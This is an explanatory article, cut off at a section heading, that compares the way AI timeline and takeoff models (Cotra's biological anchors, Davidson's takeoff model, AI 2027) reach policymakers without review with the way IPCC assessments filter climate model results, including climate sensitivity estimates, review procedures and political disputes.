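# How AI timeline models reach policymakers without an IPCC-style assessment

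## Timeline models, takeoff models and the idea of an assessment filter

An AI timeline model calculates a probability distribution for the date when artificial intelligence reaches a stated level of capability, such as doing most paid work at least as well as people do. Officials have reasons to want such estimates, because the date affects how soon they need safety rules, security measures and plans for workers whose jobs disappear.

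Most of this research appears outside academic journals. *Artificial General Intelligence Forecasting and Scenario Analysis* (Sarma, Bhatt and colleagues, 2026), a survey of the field for the American policy research organisation RAND, found it mainly on blogs, discussion forums, prediction platforms and the websites of research groups, but judged it highly influential. Legislators and advisers have largely seen the forecasts as the authors posted them.

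Climate projections reach policymakers through the Intergovernmental Panel on Climate Change (IPCC), a United Nations body. The IPCC assesses the published research and states how confident scientists are in it, and member governments approve the wording of the summary they receive. AI forecasts have mostly reached policymakers without such an assessment. People who follow the field disagree about whether this has been harmful, helpful or of little consequence.

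### Three kinds of document

The best-known timeline report is *Forecasting TAI with biological anchors* (Cotra, 2020), which Ajeya Cotra wrote as a researcher at Open Philanthropy, a philanthropic funder now called Coefficient Giving. It estimates when a developer could afford to train "transformative AI", meaning AI with at least as profound an effect on the world as the Industrial Revolution. Cotra estimated how much computation the training might take, largely by analogy with the human brain and its evolution, and then projected when that much would become affordable. *Grokking Bioanchors*, a summary by Epoch AI, a research group that tracks trends in AI, gives the resulting probability as about 8% before 2030, 47% before 2050 and 78% before 2100. Cotra chose 2050 as her median. *Red Teaming Holden Karnofsky's AI Timelines* reports that the median was 2090 under her conservative settings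 and 2040 under her aggressive ones.

A takeoff model calculates how fast AI improves after it reaches a stated level, especially once AI does AI research. Tom Davidson, also at Open Philanthropy, extended Cotra's framework to build one in *What a Compute-Centric Framework Says About Takeoff Speeds* (2023). He estimated the time between AI that could readily automate 20% of cognitive tasks (weighted by their economic value in 2020) and AI that could automate all of them. His median was about three years, with a 10% chance of less than 0.8 years and a 10% chance of more than 12.5 years.

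Other writers measure takeoff differently, so the term can easily mislead in a briefing. The philosopher Nick Bostrom measured it from human-level AI to superintelligence. The AI researcher Paul Christiano asked whether the world economy would complete a four-year doubling before it completed a one-year doubling. Davidson's three years cover the period leading up to human-level AI, and he guessed that getting from there to superintelligence would take less than another year.

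The third kind of document is the scenario essay, a dated narrative of how AI development might unfold. *AI 2027* (Kokotajlo, Alexander and colleagues, 2025) predicted that the effects of superhuman AI over the next decade would exceed those of the Industrial Revolution, and told the story of a fictional company, OpenBrain, that develops superhuman AI in 2027. Daniel Kokotajlo is a former OpenAI researcher, and Scott Alexander is a blogger who rewrote the material in a livelier style. The team drew on trend extrapolations, about 25 tabletop exercises and comments from more than 100 people, and wrote two endings, a race and a slowdown. They described their goal as predictive accuracy and said that the scenario was not a recommendation. In November 2025 they added a note saying that 2027 had been their most likely single year, while their medians were somewhat later. The median falls after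 the most likely year when more than half of the probability is on later years.

Cotra's and Davidson's calculations are both based on training compute, the number of arithmetic operations used to train a model, usually measured in floating-point operations (FLOP). Kokotajlo and colleagues put GPT-3, OpenAI's 2020 language model, at 3 × 10²³ FLOP and its successor GPT-4 at 2 × 10²⁵. The hypotheses Cotra gave most weight have medians between roughly 10³¹ and 10³⁸ FLOP, so even the low end is half a million times GPT-4's total.

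Those requirements assume the algorithms of 2020, though, and algorithms improve. Effective compute is training compute adjusted for that improvement:

effective compute = software efficiency × physical compute

If researchers find a method that gets the same result from a tenth of the operations, each operation counts as ten in measuring effective compute. Davidson guessed that training AI able to perform all cognitive tasks would take about 10,000 times as much effective compute as training AI able to perform 20% of them, and allowed for anything from ten times to a hundred million times. A developer could achieve that increase with more chips, better algorithms or both.

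An auditor can in principle count physical operations, but effective compute is harder to measure, because to call one algorithm ten times as efficient as another, you must first decide what counts as an equally capable result. The AI Futures Project, the group behind *AI 2027*, made this point in its mid-2026 forecast update and now displays its forecasts by default on an index of capabilities.

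### What an assessment filter does

An assessment filter is a standing procedure that selects, reviews and weighs research and rates confidence in it before anyone presents it to governments as advice. The phrase is a working label for comparing climate with AI, not an established term, and the division into five functions is also for convenience.

- Selecting the literature. A group decides, by rules it has stated beforehand, which studies count. With AI forecasts the choice of rule matters at once, since a filter that admitted only journal articles would shut out Cotra, Davidson and *AI 2027* together. A filter that admitted everything would need some other way to separate a 200-page report from a confident blog post.
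- Outside review. People with no part in the work look for errors, and somebody other than the author checks that the author has answered them. Cotra asked for feedback when she released her draft, and *Roodman's Thoughts on Biological Anchors*, a forum post, points to a public folder of reviews. That is more openness than many journals offer. But no editor could hold the report back until she had dealt with the objections, and as late as 2026 Sarma and colleagues found that nobody had systematically replicated either her model or Davidson's.
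- Weighing conflicting results. The assessors set rival findings side by side and work out why they differ. Davidson did a little of this himself. His model gives 2043 as the median year for human-level AI where Cotra's gives 2053, although he used the same distribution over training requirements. He traced the gap to larger assumed spending, to the help that AI gives AI research, and to the chance of running systems on enormous amounts of compute once they exist.
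- Rating confidence. A probability distribution covers the uncertainty inside a model, and a confidence rating concerns how far to trust the model at all. Davidson's simulation put 80% of the probability between 0.8 and 12.5 years. When he adjusted by eye for what the simulation left out, his own range widened to between 0.3 and 20. Sarma and colleagues went further and graded kinds of evidence, rating trends in compute as highly robust and specific timeline predictions as low.
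- Securing governments' acceptance. Delegates agree to the wording, which makes it awkward for a government to dispute the findings afterwards. None of the three AI documents went through anything similar. The price is time, and perhaps sharpness, since a sentence that every delegation can live with may be duller than the one the scientists first wrote.

Journal peer review does much less than this. An editor sends one manuscript to a few referees, who judge whether its methods support its conclusions. They have no duty to help officials use those conclusions. In a survey of AI researchers by Katja Grace and colleagues, published in the *Journal of Artificial Intelligence Research* in 2025, the median forecast was 2047 for machines that outperform humans at every task and 2116 for the full automation of labour. Referees can accept both figures because the questions were worded differently,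 but a labour ministry still has to decide whether to plan for the 2040s or the next century.

Setting up an assessment filter would not have produced a mature science for it to assess. In Cold Takes' *Forecasting Transformative AI*, Holden Karnofsky, who recommended Cotra's method as the best available, conceded that it had little history, whereas large numbers of experts had worked on climate models for decades. Weighing conflicting results requires several independent results. Davidson built directly on Cotra's work, so agreement between the two is weaker evidence than agreement between independent researchers would be. Assessors of AI forecasts might have spent much of the early period reporting that the evidence was thin, which would still have been useful to a minister who had been given a chart with 2050 on it.

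### Four grades of uptake

Policymakers can be said to "use" one of these forecasts whether they only glance at it or change the law because of it. A four-grade scale separates these levels of use. The examples are invented, as is the forecast they all concern, that AI will do most office work by 2035.

| Grade | Meaning | Invented example |
|---|---|---|
| Exposure | An official read it | A deputy minister reads the forecast on a flight and mentions it to a colleague |
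| Citation | An official document or hearing used it | A parliamentary committee quotes the 2035 date in its report on jobs |
| Adoption | Its number or assumption entered a rule or plan | The ministry's retraining plan takes 2035 as its planning date |
| Effect | It changed a decision | The cabinet had meant to start retraining in 2032, and moves the start to 2029 because of the forecast |

The grades don't always occur in order. An official may act on a blog post and then cite a more respectable source. A planner who has already settled on 2035 may look for a forecast that matches, and then the forecast appears in the plan without changing it.

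Exposure is the easiest grade to document and the least informative. Suppose an observer starts with a 10% chance that the imaginary forecast changed an official's decision, then learns that the official had read it. Assume that the official would certainly have read the forecast if it changed the decision, and that half of the officials in such posts would have read it anyway. Learning this doubles the odds from 1 to 9 to 2 to 9, which raises the probability from 10% to about 18%. The more widely a document circulates among officials, the less an observer learns from finding one more reader.

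Policymakers also hear similar predictions from other sources. Kokotajlo and colleagues themselves point out that the heads of OpenAI, Google DeepMind and Anthropic had all predicted artificial general intelligence (AGI), roughly human-level AI, within five years. A senator who grew worried in the summer of 2025 could have been influenced by any of them. Sarma and colleagues also observe that two people who accept identical forecasts may decide differently because they have different aims, constraints and tolerance for risk. A government official and a venture capitalist, for example, may draw different lessons from an early date.

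Better evidence that a forecast had an effect would be drafts from before and after it, or minutes that record the reason for a change. A distinctive number that can have come from only one source also helps, although it is stronger evidence that the forecast was adopted than that it had an effect. Testimony is most useful from people with nothing to gain by it, because forecasters like to be seen as influential and politicians sometimes like to be seen as well read.

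### What is in dispute

Some see the unfiltered route as a failure of evidence. Sarma and colleagues want influential AI models to face adversarial scrutiny comparable to what climate models and macroeconomic projections receive, from institutions independent of the companies whose future is in question. The later history of Cotra's report supports their argument. In February 2026, Scott Alexander concluded in *What Happened With Bio Anchors?*, on his blog Astral Codex Ten, that one input had caused most of the report's error. Cotra had assumed that algorithms improve by about 30% a year, and later data suggested about 200%. With updated inputs, Davidson's model gives a date of about 2030. Cotra had written that she spent less time on algorithmic progress than on any other main part of the model, a remark an outside reviewer would have challenged.

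However, the mistake made AI look further off than it now appears, so any official who relied on the report erred towards calm. This helps the case of those who see the forecasts as an early warning that a slow filter would have blocked. Their best argument is the pace of events. According to the AI Futures Project's *Q1 2026 Timelines Update* (2026), Kokotajlo's median date for fully automated coding moved from late 2029 to mid-2028 in about three months. By mid-2026 the AI Futures Project estimated that reality was advancing at roughly 70–90% of the speed in *AI 2027*. The project was grading its own scenario, but the result is respectable, and a cautious panel might never have approved the scenario. Sarma and colleagues want scrutiny but accept part of the argument. They write that if transformative capabilities emerge in the late 2020s, annual assessments will come too slowly to inform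 decisions.

The models may not have moved policy, though both camps assume they did. Sarma and colleagues report that decision-makers have historically underused forecasts, partly because they can't learn from a probability alone whether anything they do would change it. They also credit Cotra's and Davidson's models with shaping expectations in research, industry and government, and Epoch AI reported in 2022, on anecdotal evidence, that Cotra's results had already informed work on AI governance. On the four-grade scale, shaping expectations counts as exposure, and perhaps as something more that nobody has yet documented. Neither source identifies a rule, budget or start date that changed because of a model.

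## How climate model results pass through the IPCC

Before the IPCC set up its assessment procedure, climate modellers reached politicians much as AI forecasters do now, through papers, briefings or committee appearances. The procedure takes years, requires hundreds of unpaid scientists and sometimes fails, but it gives governments a judgement that no single modelling team can make about its own work, namely how far to trust the models.

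### Before the IPCC

In 1979 Frank Press, science adviser to President Jimmy Carter, asked the US National Academy of Sciences to examine forecasts of warming from carbon dioxide. The meteorologist Jule Charney gathered a small group of scientists for a week that July in Woods Hole, Massachusetts. They had simulations from two teams, Syukuro Manabe's in Princeton and James Hansen's at NASA's Goddard Institute for Space Studies in New York. The more realistic simulations warmed by 2 to 3.5 °C when the modellers doubled the carbon dioxide in the air. Charney's group looked for physical effects that both teams could have missed, found none large enough to cancel the warming, and widened the range to allow for errors. Their report, *Carbon Dioxide and Climate*, put the warming near 3 °C, give or take 1.5 °C.

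The panel acted as a small assessment filter, though not a permanent one. Neither Manabe nor Hansen sat on it, and its members stated more uncertainty than the spread of the models implied. Forster, Storelvmo and colleagues (2021) note in *The Earth's Energy Budget, Climate Feedbacks and Climate Sensitivity*, a chapter of the IPCC's 2021 report, that the previous assessment still gave the panel's range of 1.5 to 4.5 °C as the likely range.

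Nine years later, Hansen presented his results directly to policymakers. On 23 June 1988 he told the Senate Committee on Energy and Natural Resources that he was 99% confident the recent warming was a real trend and not chance variation. He also showed the senators temperature curves from his model under three scenarios. Emissions grew fast in scenario A and more slowly in B, and in C governments curbed them sharply by 2000. The paper describing the scenarios appeared in the *Journal of Geophysical Research* that August, so the senators saw the curves before most climate scientists could read how Hansen's team had produced them.

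Hansen was right about the trend, but his numbers were too high, partly because his model warmed by 4.2 °C for doubled carbon dioxide and partly because scenario B, which he considered the most plausible, assumed more methane and industrial gases than people later emitted. The curves were also easy to misuse. In 1998 the climatologist Patrick Michaels showed a House committee only scenario A, leaving out the slower path Hansen had considered more likely, and argued that Hansen's forecast had failed.

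The World Meteorological Organization (WMO) and the UN Environment Programme founded the IPCC in 1988. Hansen's testimony made newspaper front pages that same year, but it did not start the planning for the panel, which the two organisations had already begun.

### From model run to approved summary

The IPCC does not run climate models. Modelling centres around the world run the same set of experiments through the Coupled Model Intercomparison Project (CMIP), which the World Climate Research Programme coordinates, and put the output in a shared archive. In one standard experiment, each centre abruptly quadruples the carbon dioxide in its simulated atmosphere and runs its model for 150 years. Because every centre makes the same change, differences in the resulting warming come from the models and not from different assumptions about future emissions. The IPCC's 2021 report drew on CMIP6,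 the sixth round of the project.

Researchers then analyse the archive and publish papers. *Causes of Higher Climate Sensitivity in CMIP6 Models* (Zelinka, Myers and colleagues, 2019) calculates how much 27 of the new models warm when carbon dioxide doubles, and finds that ten warm by more than 4.5 °C. *Geophysical Research Letters* accepted the paper ten weeks after receiving it, and any government could have read it then.

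To decide what its next report will cover, the IPCC has experts draft an outline for each of three working groups, which deal with physical science (Working Group I), impacts and adaptation (II), and cutting emissions (III). Member governments must agree to the outlines, and some of the political struggle starts at this stage. Oil-producing countries have at times opposed even the words "fossil fuel".

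*NeurIPS should lead scientific consensus on AI policy* (Bommasani, 2025), which draws lessons from the IPCC for AI researchers, describes how the panel chooses its authors. Governments and other organisations nominate experts, and the IPCC's Bureau chooses among them for their expertise while balancing regions, genders, institutions and disciplines. By the IPCC's count, the 2021 Working Group I report had 234 volunteer authors, who assessed about 14,000 publications. The climate sensitivity chapter had two coordinating lead authors, ten lead authors, and three review editors to check that the authors dealt properly with criticism.

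IPCC authors may cite work published outside journals. The IPCC's *Preparing Reports* makes the author teams responsible for checking the quality of such sources. An AI panel would need a similar rule for most of its literature.

IPCC authors write several drafts of a report. Experts comment on the first draft, and both experts and governments comment on the second, which comes with an early version of the Summary for Policymakers. Governments then send written comments on the final version of the summary. Almost anyone with relevant knowledge can join the expert review. Reviewers declare their own expertise, so the IPCC (2024) warns in a fact sheet that having reviewed a draft does not prove expertise.

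For the 2021 report, 1,891 experts and 47 governments sent comments:

| Stage | Comments |
|---|---|
| First draft | 23,462 |
| Second draft | 51,387 |
| Final distribution to governments | 3,158 |
| Total | 78,007 |

That is about 333 comments per author. Under the IPCC (2024) review rules, authors must reply in writing to every comment on the first two drafts, and the panel later publishes the replies. About three-quarters of the panel's 195 member states sent no comments.

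Finally, government delegates meet the authors to approve the summary, which in 2021 was about 30 pages drawn from a report of 2,500. They held that session online over two weeks. The IPCC (2024) distinguishes three kinds of endorsement:

- Approval applies to the Summary for Policymakers. Delegates discuss it line by line until they agree, in consultation with the scientists who drafted it.
- Acceptance applies to the full report. Governments acknowledge it as a comprehensive, objective and balanced account, without going through the text.
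- Adoption applies to the Synthesis Report, which combines the findings of the working groups. Delegates take it section by section.

Governments approve the summary before they accept the full report, and authors may then change the chapters to match the approved wording. As a safeguard, the authors are in the room when governments negotiate the summary, and according to the Climate Service Center's *IPCC AR6 made easy*, they decide whether an amendment that a government proposes is scientifically correct. A delegation can therefore hold out for vaguer wording, or for no statement at all, but it can't insert a claim that the authors reject.

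### Confidence and likelihood

IPCC authors use two scales, and newspaper accounts often merge them. Confidence runs from very low to very high and expresses how good the evidence is and how well experts and studies agree. Likelihood expresses a probability, and each term has a fixed meaning:

| Term | Probability |
|---|---|
| Virtually certain | 99–100% |
| Extremely likely | 95–100% |
| Very likely | 90–100% |
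| Likely | 66–100% |
| More likely than not | Above 50% |
| About as likely as not | 33–66% |
| Unlikely | 0–33% |
| Very unlikely | 0–10% |
| Extremely unlikely | 0–5% |
| Exceptionally unlikely | 0–1% |

"Likely" is weaker in IPCC reports than in ordinary speech. If the authors are well calibrated, up to a third of the outcomes they call likely will not happen. A likely range for a quantity such as future warming leaves roughly a one-in-six chance that the true value is below the range and the same chance that it is above. A very likely range leaves about a one-in-twenty chance on each side.

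IPCC authors can rate one statement on both the likelihood and confidence scales. Forster and colleagues judge it very unlikely, with high confidence, that changes in clouds will on balance reduce global warming. "Very unlikely" means a probability of at most 10%, and "high confidence" is their judgment of the evidence for that probability.

### A worked example: climate sensitivity

Equilibrium climate sensitivity is the warming that eventually follows a doubling of carbon dioxide. In its simplest form the calculation is a division:

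climate sensitivity = −F ÷ λ

F is the extra energy that the doubled carbon dioxide traps, in watts per square metre. The feedback parameter λ is how much the planet's energy balance changes with each degree of warming, and it is negative because a warmer planet sheds more heat to space. Forster and colleagues put F at 3.93 and λ at about −1.3, which gives 3.0 °C of warming.

Most of the difficulty in estimating the sensitivity comes from λ, and above all from clouds. Low clouds reflect sunlight, so if warming thins them, the planet absorbs more energy, λ moves closer to zero and the sensitivity rises. Changing λ from −1.3 to −1.8 lowers the sensitivity from 3.0 to 2.2 °C, but an equal shift in the other direction, to −0.8, raises it to 4.9 °C. This is why scientists have found it easier to rule out low sensitivities than high ones.

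Zelinka and colleagues estimated the sensitivity of each CMIP6 model from the experiment with quadrupled carbon dioxide. They plotted the energy imbalance against the temperature for each simulated year, extended the line to the point where the imbalance would be zero, and halved the resulting warming to get the figure for a doubling. The estimates ranged from 1.8 to 5.6 °C, compared with 2.1 to 4.7 °C for the previous generation of models, and the average rose from 3.3 to 3.9 °C. The increase in the spread was statistically significant, but the increase in the average was not. The researchers traced most of the rise to low clouds outside the tropics, which thinned and shrank more with warming in the new models. They called for urgent work on whether these "hot" models were plausible, and did not conclude that the higher figures were right.

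Earlier IPCC authors might simply have raised their estimate. Up to the panel's third assessment, in 2001, figures taken straight from climate models were the main evidence on sensitivity. Forster and colleagues left such figures out of their range altogether. Models already contributed to the other kinds of evidence, for instance in estimating how clouds respond, so adding their overall results would have counted them twice. The authors relied on four lines of evidence:

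| Evidence | Central estimate (°C) | Likely (°C) | Very likely (°C) |
|---|---|---|---|
| Process studies | 3.4 | 2.5–5.1 | 2.1–7.7 |
| Measured warming | 2.5–3.5 | Above 2.2 | Above 1.8 |
| Past climates | 3.3–3.4 | Below 4.5 | Above 1.5 |
| Emergent constraints | 2.4–3.3 | Not given | 1.5–5.0 |
| Combined assessment | 3 | 2.5–4 | 2–5 |

Process studies estimate the climate feedback parameter, λ, by adding up the contributions of water vapour, ice, clouds and other components, using satellite data, theory and detailed simulations. The total was −1.16 W/m² per °C, with a very likely range from −1.81 to −0.51. Dividing the forcing from doubled CO₂, 3.93 W/m², by these values without their minus signs gives a climate sensitivity of 3.4 °C, with a range from about 2 to almost 8 °C. This evidence alone would not have ruled out the hottest models.

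From thermometer records alone, a government could rule out a very low climate sensitivity but would learn little about the worst case. If the planet kept responding as it has since the 19th century, the sensitivity would be about 2.5 °C. But the uneven pattern of ocean warming so far has probably held warming back. When Forster and colleagues allowed for a large change in that pattern, the central estimate rose to 3.5 °C and the top of the range to 13.8 °C.

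Past climates help limit the high end of climate sensitivity estimates. At the coldest point of the last ice age the world was 5 to 7 °C colder than before industrialisation, and researchers have a fair idea of how much greenhouse gases and ice sheets contributed. If the climate were extremely sensitive, the changes in both should have made the world even colder. Modellers had trouble reproducing the ice age with some of the hot models, and a number of the hot models also fitted recent warming badly.

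An emergent constraint is a relationship that researchers find across many models, for example that models that simulate more warming since the 1970s also have higher climate sensitivity. Researchers then use the observed warming to identify the most credible sensitivity values. None of these studies put the top of the very likely range above 5 °C. Forster and colleagues still widened the range they drew from the studies, because many of the same models were reused across them and the method was new.

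To combine the four lines of evidence, the authors reasoned that a value is even less probable when two independent lines each make it improbable. Working to the nearest half degree, they settled on 2 to 5 °C as the very likely range. They put each bound of the likely range about halfway between the best estimate and the corresponding very likely bound, which gives 2.5 to 4 °C. This last step was rough, but the result agrees closely with the likely range of 2.6 to 4.1 °C in a formal statistical review that Steven Sherwood and colleagues published in 2020. Four of the chapter's twelve principal authors had also worked on that review, so the agreement is weaker confirmation than it would be if the two groups had no members in common.

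The models' range of 1.8 to 5.6 °C runs from the lowest result to the highest, while the IPCC's likely range of 2.5 to 4 °C covers only the middle two-thirds of the probability. The very likely range of 2 to 5 °C is a fairer comparison, and it is still narrower than the models' range. The IPCC gave the upper end of the very likely range only medium confidence because it could not rule out a sensitivity above 5 °C.

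For its 2021 report, the IPCC weighted the models' forecasts of warming this century by how well each model matched past temperatures, then combined the result with a simpler model tuned to the assessed climate sensitivity. A group of climate scientists calculated in Carbon Brief's *Guest post* (2022) that this lowered projected warming in 2100 by 0.2 to 0.7 °C, depending on emissions, compared with a plain average of the CMIP6 models. Without this correction, policymakers would have received a higher projection than the evidence supported.

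Governments did not change the sensitivity figures when they approved the summary. It gives the best estimate and both ranges, with high confidence in the lower end of the very likely range (2 °C) and medium confidence in the upper end (5 °C). The shorter list of IPCC headline statements mentions only the best estimate of 3 °C and a "narrower range" than before. A minister who read only the headline statements would not know the range or that its upper end was less certain.

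The correction also failed to reach many scientists. The IPCC published its adjusted projections only as global averages, so researchers who needed projections of local heatwaves or rainfall went back to the raw models. *Climate simulations* (2022), a comment in *Nature* by the scientists who wrote the guest post, urged colleagues to follow the IPCC. It suggested dropping models whose shorter-term response to carbon dioxide lay outside the assessed likely range, which would exclude about 40% of them. It conceded that this had a drawback, since a model can be too hot globally and still be useful on, say, drought in the American southwest. It also favoured keeping the hot models for studying unlikely disasters. Bloch-Johnson, Rugenstein and colleagues (2022) disagreed with dropping models in a letter to the same journal, *Climate impact assessments should not discount 'hot' models*.

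### Errors, pressure and delay

The IPCC's worst known mistake was in its 2007 Working Group II report, where the chapter on Asia said the likelihood of Himalayan glaciers disappearing by 2035 was "very high". Glaciers hundreds of metres thick cannot melt that fast. The authors had taken the date from a 2005 report by the environmental group WWF, which had relied on a 1999 *New Scientist* article based on remarks by one glaciologist. Reviewers had questioned the passage, but the authors kept the date. The IPCC admitted the error in January 2010.

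The date never appeared in the Summary for Policymakers, but every stage that should have caught the mistake had missed it, and the panel's reputation suffered considerably. UN Secretary-General Ban Ki-moon and the IPCC's chair, Rajendra Pachauri, asked the InterAcademy Council, an organisation of national science academies, to review the whole procedure. In August 2010 its committee judged the process successful overall, but wanted review editors to use their authority, authors to flag unpublished sources, and the panel to adopt a proper policy on conflicts of interest. It also criticised Working Group II authors for expressing high confidence in statements with little evidence behind them, a use of the confidence scale that gave weak claims more authority than they would have had in plain prose.

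Government pressure usually harms the summary by removing material from it. *The Politics of Approval*, a study of the final negotiating session, traces sentences and figures from the summary into ministers' speeches, press coverage and climate negotiations. Delegates therefore have good reason to fight over them. At the 2014 session on cutting emissions, the economist Robert Stavins, who shared responsibility for the material on international cooperation, saw governments remove almost three-quarters of his section's text from the summary. Delegates in the same session also cut figures that grouped countries by income. The deleted material stayed in the underlying chapters, which few ministers read.

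The IPCC process's other weakness is that it is slow. The Council on Foreign Relations' *The UN's AI Panel Could Shape Global Governance* puts an assessment cycle at six to seven years. The last two Working Group I reports came out eight years apart, and the IPCC gave its verdict on the hot models about 20 months after Zelinka's paper was accepted. Such delays are tolerable for climate sensitivity, whose estimated range had barely changed since 1979, but less so for AI forecasts, which can shift by a year in a few months.

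The current cycle may be slower still, because governments can't agree when it should end. Some want all three working group reports in time for the second "global stocktake", a review of progress under the Paris Agreement that finishes in late 2028. According to Carbon Brief's October *Q&A* (2026), India, Kenya, Russia and Saudi Arabia are among the most vocal countries that want the reports on impacts and on cutting emissions to come afterwards. A Pacific island envoy called the delay a "travesty". Delegates meeting in Addis Ababa in October 2026 failed to settle the timetable for the sixth session in a row.

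Those who favour a later date argue that fitting science to a diplomatic calendar politicises it, which is a reasonable argument as well as a convenient one. *Suspended 65th session of the IPCC to resume in December* (Bomzan, 2026) notes that the IPCC selected the authors only in August 2025 and that the technical phase of the stocktake ends in June 2028. To meet that date, the authors would have to finish in under three years. The options discussed in Addis Ababa ranged from finishing all three reports by September 2028 to holding the last until July 2029. Even the quickest option would deliver two of the three after the technical phase had ended.

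The dispute then spread to the budget, because a spending plan implies a schedule. Without an agreed budget for 2027, the secretariat could not have paid for author meetings, even with money in the bank. Governments avoided this by agreeing a partial budget at an online session in early December. The chair, Jim Skea, called it a "severe compromise", according to Carbon Brief's December *Q&A* (2026). A negotiator from Chad said that fewer than ten African countries managed to take part. The delegates postponed the decision on the timetable again, to a meeting in Singapore in March 2027, although Skea had said that publishing in time for the stocktake would require a decision before the end of 2026.

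The IPCC decides by consensus, so a few determined governments can hold up everyone else. Dropping that rule would probably also weaken governments' commitment to the summaries they approve.

### Going around the IPCC

A government that dislikes an assessment can commission another, as the United States did in 2025. Energy Secretary Chris Wright chose five researchers known for doubting mainstream conclusions about climate change: John Christy, Judith Curry, Steven Koonin, Ross McKitrick and Roy Spencer. They wrote *A Critical Review of Impacts of Greenhouse Gas Emissions on the U.S. Climate* in about two months, and the Energy Department released it in July. They argued, among other things, that many climate models predict too much warming, a problem the IPCC had dealt with four years earlier.

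On the day the report came out, the Environmental Protection Agency (EPA) cited it in support of a proposal to repeal the agency's 2009 "endangerment finding", the legal basis for federal limits on greenhouse gases from vehicles. That counts as at least "citation" on the four-grade scale of uptake.

The department opened the report to public comment only after releasing it. Andrew Dessler and Robert Kopp organised more than 85 scientists, who replied in September with a review of over 400 pages. They accused the report's five authors of using evidence selectively and misrepresenting published work. That month, the US National Academies of Sciences, Engineering, and Medicine concluded that the 2009 finding had been right and that stronger evidence now supported it.

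Two advocacy groups, the Environmental Defense Fund and the Union of Concerned Scientists, challenged the procedure in court. They cited the Federal Advisory Committee Act, which requires federal advisory groups to have balanced membership and work in the open. Wright dissolved the group in September. In January 2026 a federal judge in Massachusetts, William Young, ruled that the department had broken the law.

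It is harder to establish whether the report changed anything. The EPA completed the repeal in February 2026, but it based the decision on its reading of the Clean Air Act, not on the five authors' science. The administration had wanted the repeal before it had the report, so the report may only have been used to justify a decision already made. Still, the scientists and litigants who responded to the report could show where it departed from a published body of assessed evidence and from a law on how advisers must work.

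### The United States and the IPCC today

On 7 January 2026, President Donald Trump ordered federal agencies to leave 66 international bodies, including the IPCC, and to stop taking part in or funding their work as far as the law allows. He gave the order in *Withdrawing the United States From International Organizations, Conventions, and Treaties* (2026), a memorandum in the Federal Register.

The IPCC has no treaty to leave, however, and it replied the next day that participation is voluntary and open to every member of the UN or the WMO, "with or without a formal announcement". In practice the US government had already withdrawn. Carbon Brief's *Q&A* on the withdrawal reports that US delegates missed the session in Hangzhou in early 2025, the first plenary without them since 1988, and the one in Lima that October. It also reports that NASA ended the contract for the technical staff supporting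 Working Group III, and that the government nominated no authors for the current reports and contributed no money in 2025, although the United States had provided about 30% of all voluntary contributions over the panel's history. Bloomberg Law's *Major United Nations Report Faces Budget Woes Amid US Pull Back* (2026) adds that the country was absent again from the March 2026 session in Bangkok.

American scientists still take part in the IPCC. Carbon Brief counted 55 authors from US institutions on the three current working group reports. Other organisations nominated them, and a group of US universities and research institutions has been raising money for their travel. These scientists can still shape the chapters, but their government will have no say in the wording of the summaries as long as it stays away. A later administration could reverse this by sending delegates to the next session.

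## What AI timeline and takeoff models compute, and who checked them

AI forecasters have no equivalent of the shared experiments that climate modellers run. Each team picks its own milestone and inputs, and mostly picks its own reviewers. Three models have been especially influential: Ajeya Cotra's "biological anchors", Tom Davidson's takeoff model, and the timelines model that accompanied *AI 2027*. Many of the modelling choices in the *AI 2027* model came from Davidson's, which built on Cotra's.

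### Cotra's biological anchors

Cotra's forecast date is the year when the computation a developer can afford reaches the amount required to train transformative AI.

Nobody knows the requirement, so she spread her probability over six reference points, which she called anchors:

| Anchor | What Cotra counted | Weight |
|---|---|---|
| Lifetime | What a human brain computes while growing up, about 10²⁴ FLOP before adjustments | 5% |
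| Short-horizon network | Training a brain-sized network that gets feedback within seconds or minutes | 20% |
| Medium-horizon network | The same, with feedback after hours or days | 30% |
| Long-horizon network | The same, with feedback after weeks to years | 15% |
| Genome | Training a network with about as many parameters as the human genome has bytes | 10% |
| Evolution | What all nervous systems computed over evolutionary history, about 10⁴¹ FLOP | 10% |

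The remaining 10% covers the possibility that all six are too low. The delay before feedback matters because a system that must work for a month before each round of feedback needs far more computation per round than one that gets feedback after ten seconds. Davidson puts the difference at a factor of about 100,000.

Cotra estimated how much computation developers could afford for one training run by multiplying the money they would spend on it by the number of operations a dollar buys and by the efficiency of the algorithms.

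The growth rate of compute turns a probability distribution over the FLOP needed for transformative AI into a distribution over dates. Suppose, for illustration, that the largest affordable training run today is 10²⁶ FLOP and that effective compute grows tenfold every two years. Developers would then reach 10³⁰ FLOP in 8 years and 10³³ in 14. A forecaster who gives a 30% chance that transformative AI requires at most 10³⁰ FLOP, and a 60% chance that it requires at most 10³³, therefore gives a 30% chance that it arrives within 8 years and a 60% chance that it arrives within 14.

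The answer depends heavily on that conversion. If effective compute takes four years to grow tenfold, meeting the same two requirements takes 16 and 28 years. In Davidson's account of Cotra's assumptions, hardware and algorithms each double in efficiency every 2.5 years, and spending grows by only 3% a year once a single run costs about $200 billion. Effective compute then grows about 1.8-fold a year, so a tenfold increase takes nearly four years. If algorithms instead triple in efficiency every year, as later data suggested, a tenfold increase takes about 20 months.

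Most of the public argument was about the anchors. Eliezer Yudkowsky, a long-standing writer on the dangers of AI, published the best-known attack in December 2021. He objected that an AI would use computation so differently from a brain that we can learn little from the brain's figures. A brain runs on about 20 watts, he pointed out, and nobody would infer from this how much power an AI needs. Holden Karnofsky had published *“Biological anchors” is about bounding, not pinpointing, AI timelines* on Cold Takes a month earlier. In it he agreed with most of the specific criticisms he had heard, but still valued the method for setting rough limits on when transformative AI might arrive. This is a fair defence of the report, though it supports a much looser claim than a median year of 2050.

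Open Philanthropy, Cotra's employer, asked her for the report in 2020 and described the result as informal, according to Astral Codex Ten's *Biological Anchors*. She and Open Philanthropy could choose whom to invite as early reviewers, and at least one reviewer, the economist David Roodman, also worked there. Cotra then posted the draft online for anyone to criticise.

More criticism of the same kind might not have helped. A 2026 Astral Codex Ten retrospective judged that contemporaries who challenged Cotra's assumptions had mostly turned out to be wrong. The serious error was in her growth rate for algorithmic progress, which had attracted less attention than her comparisons with brains and evolution. Cotra moved her own median forecast to about 2040 in August 2022.

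It is hard to say whether officials had seen the model before Yudkowsky criticized it, because the draft had by then been on a public forum for more than a year. The timing is clearer for the error in algorithmic progress. More than three years before Astral Codex Ten published its post-mortem, Epoch AI reported that Cotra's results had informed governance work.

### Davidson's takeoff model

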